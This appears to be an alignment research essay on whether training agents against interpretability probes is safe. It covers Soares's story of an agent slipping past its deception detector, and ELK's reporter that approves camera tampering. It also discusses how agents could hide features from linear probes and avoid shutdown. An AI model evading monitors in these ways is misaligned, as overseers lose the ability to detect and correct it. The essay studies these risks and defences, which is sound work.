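In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Nate Soares (2023) accepts that developers might fail to identify deceptive thoughts, or might teach an agent to make them illegible, but he thinks there is a deeper problem. If deceiving its operators would help an agent reach its goals, that is a fact about the world, and an agent that is good at finding and using helpful facts can discover it.

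He illustrates this with an agent that designs microscopic machines and sends instructions to a laboratory run by people. Training has given it an internal detector that shuts down any thought leading towards deception. The story then goes roughly as follows:

1. The agent notices that long instructions cause long delays. The operators are reviewing them, but the agent can't think about this, because its detector treats thoughts about review as a first step towards deception.
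2. It extrapolates from past delays and estimates a chance of more than 1% that its next instructions will lock up the laboratory for 200 years. The operators would probably just discard the instructions, but the developers kept such interruptions out of its memory.
3. A monitoring process notices that work on the problem keeps stalling. It tries a method that has helped with many other problems, which is to translate the problem into an abstract network and search for a solution there.
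4. The search finds a way to avoid the delays, and therefore the review. The detector doesn't react, because it has never had to work on abstract networks.

Each step uses a method that is useful for innocent problems. Developers could try to extend the detector to abstract networks, but Soares thinks this might damage the agent's ability to play strategy games or route network traffic. An agent can avoid obvious thoughts of deception without losing much ability, but it would lose a great deal if it could never combine its methods in new ways.

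Soares calls the story fanciful. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) asked why the agent's easiest way round its detector would be so elaborate when a mundane one might work. Soares thought the question was fair, and his general answer is that any agent capable of such work must combine its methods somehow, and that a different agent would have different gaps. That is plausible, but the story doesn't show how often an agent would get round its detector through such a gap.

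In the story, the abstract network contains a node for each operator and records how carefully that operator checks the agent's work. A tool that tracked what the nodes stood for could reveal the plan even though a deception probe missed it. Soares would probably agree, since he says the problem is solvable for people who understand the agent's mind well enough. He objects that penalizing detected deception doesn't require or produce that understanding.

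*thoughts on solving deep deception 1* argues that an agent can mislead someone without ever thinking about how to deceive them. It describes the deception of organisms that evolved under a researcher's oversight as a property of the environment and the overseer more than of the organisms.

Soares argues that a young agent may become honest when developers penalise deceptive thoughts, because it has no other route to deception. Its honesty is then weak evidence about what it will do once it can reason more abstractly, which limits what today's experiments can show. He thinks a lasting solution would require developers either to ensure that deception serves none of the agent's goals, or to understand the agent well enough to notice when harmless thoughts begin to combine in a deceptive way.

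### The diamond in the vault

Perhaps a probe could ignore deceptive thoughts and read what the agent expects to happen. In Soares's story, overseers could then find out that nobody was going to review the instructions, regardless of how the agent had arrived at the plan. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* why it may be hard to train such a probe.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera.

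The predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, because otherwise it couldn't predict the video correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a "reporter", a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The reporter does the same job as a probe. They train it on cases simple enough that people can be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in harder cases.

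Two very different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator works out what the predictor knows and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares their answers to the question about the diamond:

| What really happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
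|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The diamond disappears and the camera is deceived | A diamond | No | Yes |

In the training cases people know what happened, so both reporters give the right answer and have the same loss. But if people mislabel 50 of 10,000 cases, the simulator can match all 10,000 labels while the translator matches only 9,950, so training favours the simulator.

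If developers then chose actions that the reporter rated as safe for the diamond, a reporter that was a human simulator would give that rating to any tampering good enough to fool a person. The system would again have an incentive to look for such tampering.

A linear probe is too simple to simulate a person's reasoning, but it may be able to read the result from the agent's activations. An agent that works with people has to predict what they will conclude. Its activations may therefore already contain a direction for "the overseers will think that the diamond is safe" as well as one for "the diamond is safe", much as a language model represents a character's false belief in a story. A probe trained on examples that people have labelled correctly could learn either direction, because both match the labels.

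Researchers have looked for training rules that favour the translator. One proposal rewards reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, since a simulator that uses only the video wouldn't respond to that state. *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a reporter that uses the internal state as a random number to pick one of the situations consistent with the video. Its answers vary as required but still don't reveal what the internal state represents.

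These arguments set a very high standard. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any proposal for which they can describe one plausible failure. In their main example, the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. They admit that a real system would be messier and that it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. A developer who accepts some risk could therefore still try the method. But the vault is an easier case than an agent's intentions, because the location of a diamond is a plain physical fact.

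ARC later tried an approach that doesn't require a translation. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes learning how the model normally comes to predict a video of a safe diamond, and raising an alarm when it reaches the same prediction in an unusual way. The alarm is meant to catch cases where the model predicts that the diamond will only appear to stay. Overseers wouldn't have to know how the model represents diamonds, but they would need many cases in which they were sure that nothing was wrong.

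### A judge that never changes

Another difficulty is that an agent's values could fade if it keeps learning after its release. The *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* author suggested to Steven Byrnes that developers could prevent this by repeating alignment training at intervals, using the kind that teaches a language model to behave as its written constitution describes.

Byrnes replied that this training works because of the human text a model first learned from. In that text, people who promise to be honest usually then say honest things. If they had always lied instead, a constitution that promised honesty would teach the model to lie. As an agent's weights move away from that starting point, developers have less reason to expect the training to work.

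They could instead rely on a fixed judge, whose weights never change, but Byrnes thinks this leads to a dilemma. If the optimisation is strong, the agent will find something that fools the judge. If it is weak, the agent may eventually drift too far from good behaviour for small corrections to bring it back. A frozen probe is a fixed judge, so the same dilemma applies to it.

Suppose that in each round of learning, new experience moves an agent's values one unit away from where developers want them, and alignment training can undo at most half a unit per round. After 100 rounds, the agent is 50 units away. If alignment training instead removes half of the total distance each round, the distance after each correction settles at one unit. Even if it removes only a tenth, the distance still settles, at nine units.

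*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* predicts something like a stable cycle of drift and correction, especially if developers use several strong and varied judges. Byrnes expects correction to weaken when the agent needs it most. His view seems more likely to hold for a frozen probe, which can become inaccurate as the agent's concepts change. Refitting the probe would require people to label behaviour they may no longer understand, which brings back the problem of the vault.

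### When hiding would cost too much

All these arguments assume that the agent can evade a probe and still think well. If it can't, training on the probe is much less dangerous. The danger should therefore grow with how easily the agent can disguise a feature without harming its thinking, and with how strongly training rewards having that feature.

Let g be what the agent gains by misbehaving, λ the penalty if the probe detects it, and c what a disguise costs in lost ability. If honest behaviour earns 0, open misbehaviour earns g − λ and disguised misbehaviour earns g − c. Honesty is the best option only if

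g < λ and g < c

Suppose misbehaviour earns the agent a reward of g = 3 and the penalty for being caught by the probe is λ = 10. If disguising the misbehaviour reduces its reward by c = 1, the agent still earns 2 and does better by hiding than by being honest. If c is 5, honesty is best. Raising λ to 100 changes neither result, because it doesn't affect c, which developers don't control.

Neel Nanda's argument about the easiest path concerns how hard each solution is for training to reach. But the agent incurs c every time it thinks, so c would still matter after very long training, or if the agent could work out a disguise for itself.

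The two quantities help distinguish cases where penalizing what a probe detects could work from cases where it has little chance. An agent can reach almost any goal more easily if nobody shuts it down, so training may strongly reward avoiding shutdown. If the only obstacle is a linear probe, the agent can probably move the relevant representation out of the probe's reach with little loss of performance. A penalty should work much better against an unnecessary shortcut that the agent has only just learned, if the probe reads a representation that the rest of the agent's thinking depends on.

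Anyone who wants to train a capable agent on a probe should therefore be able to explain why the feature the probe reads is harder to change than the misbehaviour. The experiments described earlier don't explain this, because they measure whether a model evaded a probe but rarely how much capability it lost by doing so. Researchers could estimate c by rewarding a model for hiding a feature and measuring how much worse it becomes at tasks that use the feature.

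Greater capability could raise or lower c. A larger network has more room to represent the same thing in a second way, but more of its abilities may also come to depend on the first representation.

### Concepts that an agent can't do without

Wentworth's theory of natural abstractions suggests where to look for features that are hard to hide. A natural abstraction is a summary of one part of the world that contains nearly all the information relevant to things far from that part. For example, a mechanic who knows the temperature and pressure of the air in a tyre can ignore the individual molecules. Wentworth expects many kinds of mind to learn the same summaries because the structure of the world makes them useful.

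A good summary of this type has two properties. Once you have it, knowing some parts of the system doesn't help you predict the others. You can also work it out from any reasonably large share of the parts. For example, the bias of a coin is a good summary of 1,000 flips. Once you know the bias, the first 500 flips don't help you predict the rest. You can also get a good estimate of the bias from either half of the flips.

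If "this person will come away with a false belief" were such a concept, an agent that lost it would predict people badly. But the agent might keep the concept and store it somewhere else, as in the earlier rotation example. Wentworth's hypothesis is about which concepts minds learn, and two minds could store the same concept in entirely different ways.

The hypothesis therefore does little to help a linear probe. It would be much more useful for a tool that identified a concept by its role, meaning the evidence that activates it and the predictions that depend on it. Researchers would have to build that tool and also deal with Soares's objection, because a plan can deceive people even if the agent never applies the concept of deception to it.

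### Redirecting the agent's search

Retargeting the search, Wentworth's proposal for editing an agent's goal directly, relies on natural abstractions and not on training with a probe. It has three steps:

1. Find the agent's internal concept for whatever developers want it to pursue, such as "what the user intends".
2. Find the general process by which the agent searches for ways to reach a goal.
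3. Set the goal of that process directly to the concept.

No reward depends on what the interpretability tools find, so training does not directly favour agents that mislead the tools. If the method worked, it would also remove the problem of agents learning a different goal from the one developers rewarded. Developers would still have to choose a good goal. Wentworth guesses that user intentions are easier to express in an agent's concepts than human values are.

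A commenter doubted that the systems people care about will have a general search process to redirect, because specialised shortcuts are much more efficient. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose shortcuts are for winning. If someone asked it to keep as many pawns as possible, its table of solved endgames would be useless.

Wentworth answered that general search can produce its own shortcuts. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the exit, ignoring the walls, is a useful guide wherever the exit is. He also pointed out that people are retargetable. In a couple of years, one colleague's work had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, moderating online debates and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. The first commenter accepted that retargeting might work on an agent built like that, but still expected real systems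 to be more specialised.

Partial success is also less useful here than in other schemes. A tool that can detect only that an agent is thinking about pathogens could alert an overseer but couldn't be used to rewrite a goal. Wentworth himself says the method doesn't seem robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

He expects developers to repeat the operation throughout training, starting when the search process is only partly formed. That could bring back some of the pressure the method was meant to avoid. If the task rewards the old goal, each round of training may rebuild it, much as the small network studied by Fel and colleagues rebuilt a concept that researchers kept removing. Developers who kept repairing the goal until their tools detected nothing wrong would be selecting for versions of the old goal that the tools couldn't detect.

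### Acting while the agent is weak

Soares, Wentworth and the defenders of probe training all have reasons to care about when the training happens. A weak agent can't work out how to evade a probe, and it gains less from misbehaving because it isn't yet good at it. Developers who steered it away from cheating at that stage might never have to compete with a capable agent that wanted to cheat.

The early lesson would have to keep working after developers stopped enforcing it. For example, an agent that had learned to assess its own work honestly might later help to keep itself honest. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes a proposal by the researcher Daniel Tan to test something similar in language models. A model would review each of its attempts and decide whether to learn from it, or say whether it endorsed what it had done and how it would change. If it recognised its own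 cheating, it could decline to learn from the attempt. A model that was already inclined to cheat could use the same power to protect that habit, so it matters a great deal that the model learns honesty first.

Developers may have only a short time to do this. Early in training, an agent may not have the concept of deception, so a probe would have nothing to detect. Once the agent understands people well enough to have the concept, it may soon be able to deceive them.

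The pressure to misbehave may also come later. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes estimates that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, gave in early 2024. He put the chance of catastrophic misalignment at 5–10% from scaling up pretraining alone, and at 20–25% from extensive reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks. Two years later, he thought the risk from pretraining looked smaller and the risk from reinforcement learning had hardly changed. If he is right, most of the danger arises after the period when training on a probe would be safest.

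Researchers could test part of this argument on small models. They could use a probe to train a model against cheating early in training, switch the probe off, and then reward cheating for a long time. If the model took much longer to start cheating than one without the early training, acting early would look more promising. The test wouldn't cover Soares's case, in which the agent later finds a form of deception that its early training didn't address.

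### Could interpretability become complete?

An agent could no longer evade probes if overseers understood everything inside it. Byrnes opposes training language models on probes but makes an exception for this case. Such complete understanding began to seem less remote to some people in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of Goodfire proposed in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in modern networks have one main meaning.

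Researchers long believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons to save space, an idea called superposition. For example, a well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who helped develop the older view, now thinks this neuron detects V shapes. He argues that neurons usually grow from one meaning into related ones. A neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

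His main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The audit treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI interpreted only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model.

The two results aren't directly comparable, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything*, his review of the essay. The Hindustan Times gives a closer comparison. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. That is still a large increase, though better tools and a different standard for "one meaning" contribute to it. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on where researchers set their thresholds and calls the whole essay a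 working hypothesis.

Other work supports part of it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons in a language model's MLP blocks, one of the two main kinds of component in each layer, describe its computation as sparsely as the features that sparse autoencoders extract. Linda Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees that these neurons probably aren't compressed, but she expects compression in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that carries information from layer to layer. Many probes read the residual stream, so uncompressed neurons wouldn't necessarily make those probes more reliable.

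Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and he doubts that knowing what neurons do individually can guarantee a complete picture. In an example the Hindustan Times reports, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires with a neuron for socks.

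If 1,000 neurons are active at once, they form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. Most of these combinations will mean nothing, but a list of what each neuron does won't identify the ones that matter. Many individual poles would also remain unexplained. A network with a million neurons has two million poles, so the unexplained 2–4% would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles.

Larger models may also be harder to follow on any single token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose about twentyfold, so an overseer of the largest model would have far more neurons to examine for each token.

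Cammarata is more hopeful about scale, arguing that larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise, and that each neuron researchers understand makes its neighbours easier to explain. Mapping a whole network might then be easier than picking out one vague concept such as deception, which he expects to consist of many finer parts. Jacob Hilton of ARC is much less hopeful, and estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Media Monitor*.

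Cammarata may be right, but his evidence comes from networks that nobody had trained to score well on his interpretability tools. An agent rewarded for what its neurons appear to mean might become harder to interpret. In his work on the image model, ordinary improvements to the architecture raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer from almost none to 99–100%, with the same training data and model size. This suggests a safer approach, in which developers look for designs that make capable agents easier to interpret but keep all interpretability readings out of the reward.

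### What a silent probe is worth

Until interpretability is much more complete, a capable agent's overseers will learn more when a probe raises an alarm than when it doesn't. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an agent is scheming, and that a probe raises a false alarm on 1% of honest agents. If the probe catches 90% of schemers, the absence of an alarm lowers the probability of scheming to 9%. If it catches only 5% of more capable schemers, the absence of an alarm lowers the probability only to 49%, but an alarm still raises it to 83%.

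Overseers could therefore treat an alarm from such a probe as a reason to stop, but they couldn't use the probe to certify that an agent was safe. Adding the probe's score to the reward would remove its remaining use, because training would teach the agent to avoid setting off the few alarms that remained.

This supports the view in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* that evidence of scheming should usually stop deployment. One detected case is also evidence about the training that produced the agent, and penalizing that case would leave the rest of that training unchanged. Developers could keep the agent confined while they investigated how it came to scheme.

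The same essay quotes *Catching AIs red-handed*, which recognises that some developers will refuse to stop. They may be reckless, or they may believe that holding back is dangerous, perhaps because a less careful competitor would get ahead. A rule to stop is therefore more credible if developers adopt it before any alarm and give somebody outside the project the power to enforce it. With a false alarm rate of 1%, a company that checked 200 honest agents would have to stop about two of them, so pausing an agent to investigate makes more sense than automatically deleting it.

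Overseers can watch for things other than deception. Soares suggests restricting the subjects that an agent may think about, and having it alert its operators whenever a new combination of ideas sharply raises its estimate of success. If that estimate jumped from 20% to 90% after one step, reviewers would ask what had changed. In his story, they might have noticed the abstract network that the deception detector missed. He imagines a large team of experts in AI psychology doing this work, which suggests how expensive it would be.

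Any tool that reports an agent's beliefs needs a test that could expose it as a human simulator, meaning a tool that reports what people would believe instead. Overseers could collect cases in which people first reached the wrong conclusion and later learned the truth, and keep those cases out of training. A tool that repeats the original mistakes is probably a human simulator. One that gives the right answers might still be simulating the better-informed investigators who discovered the truth, so it could fail when an agent does something that no investigator would work out.
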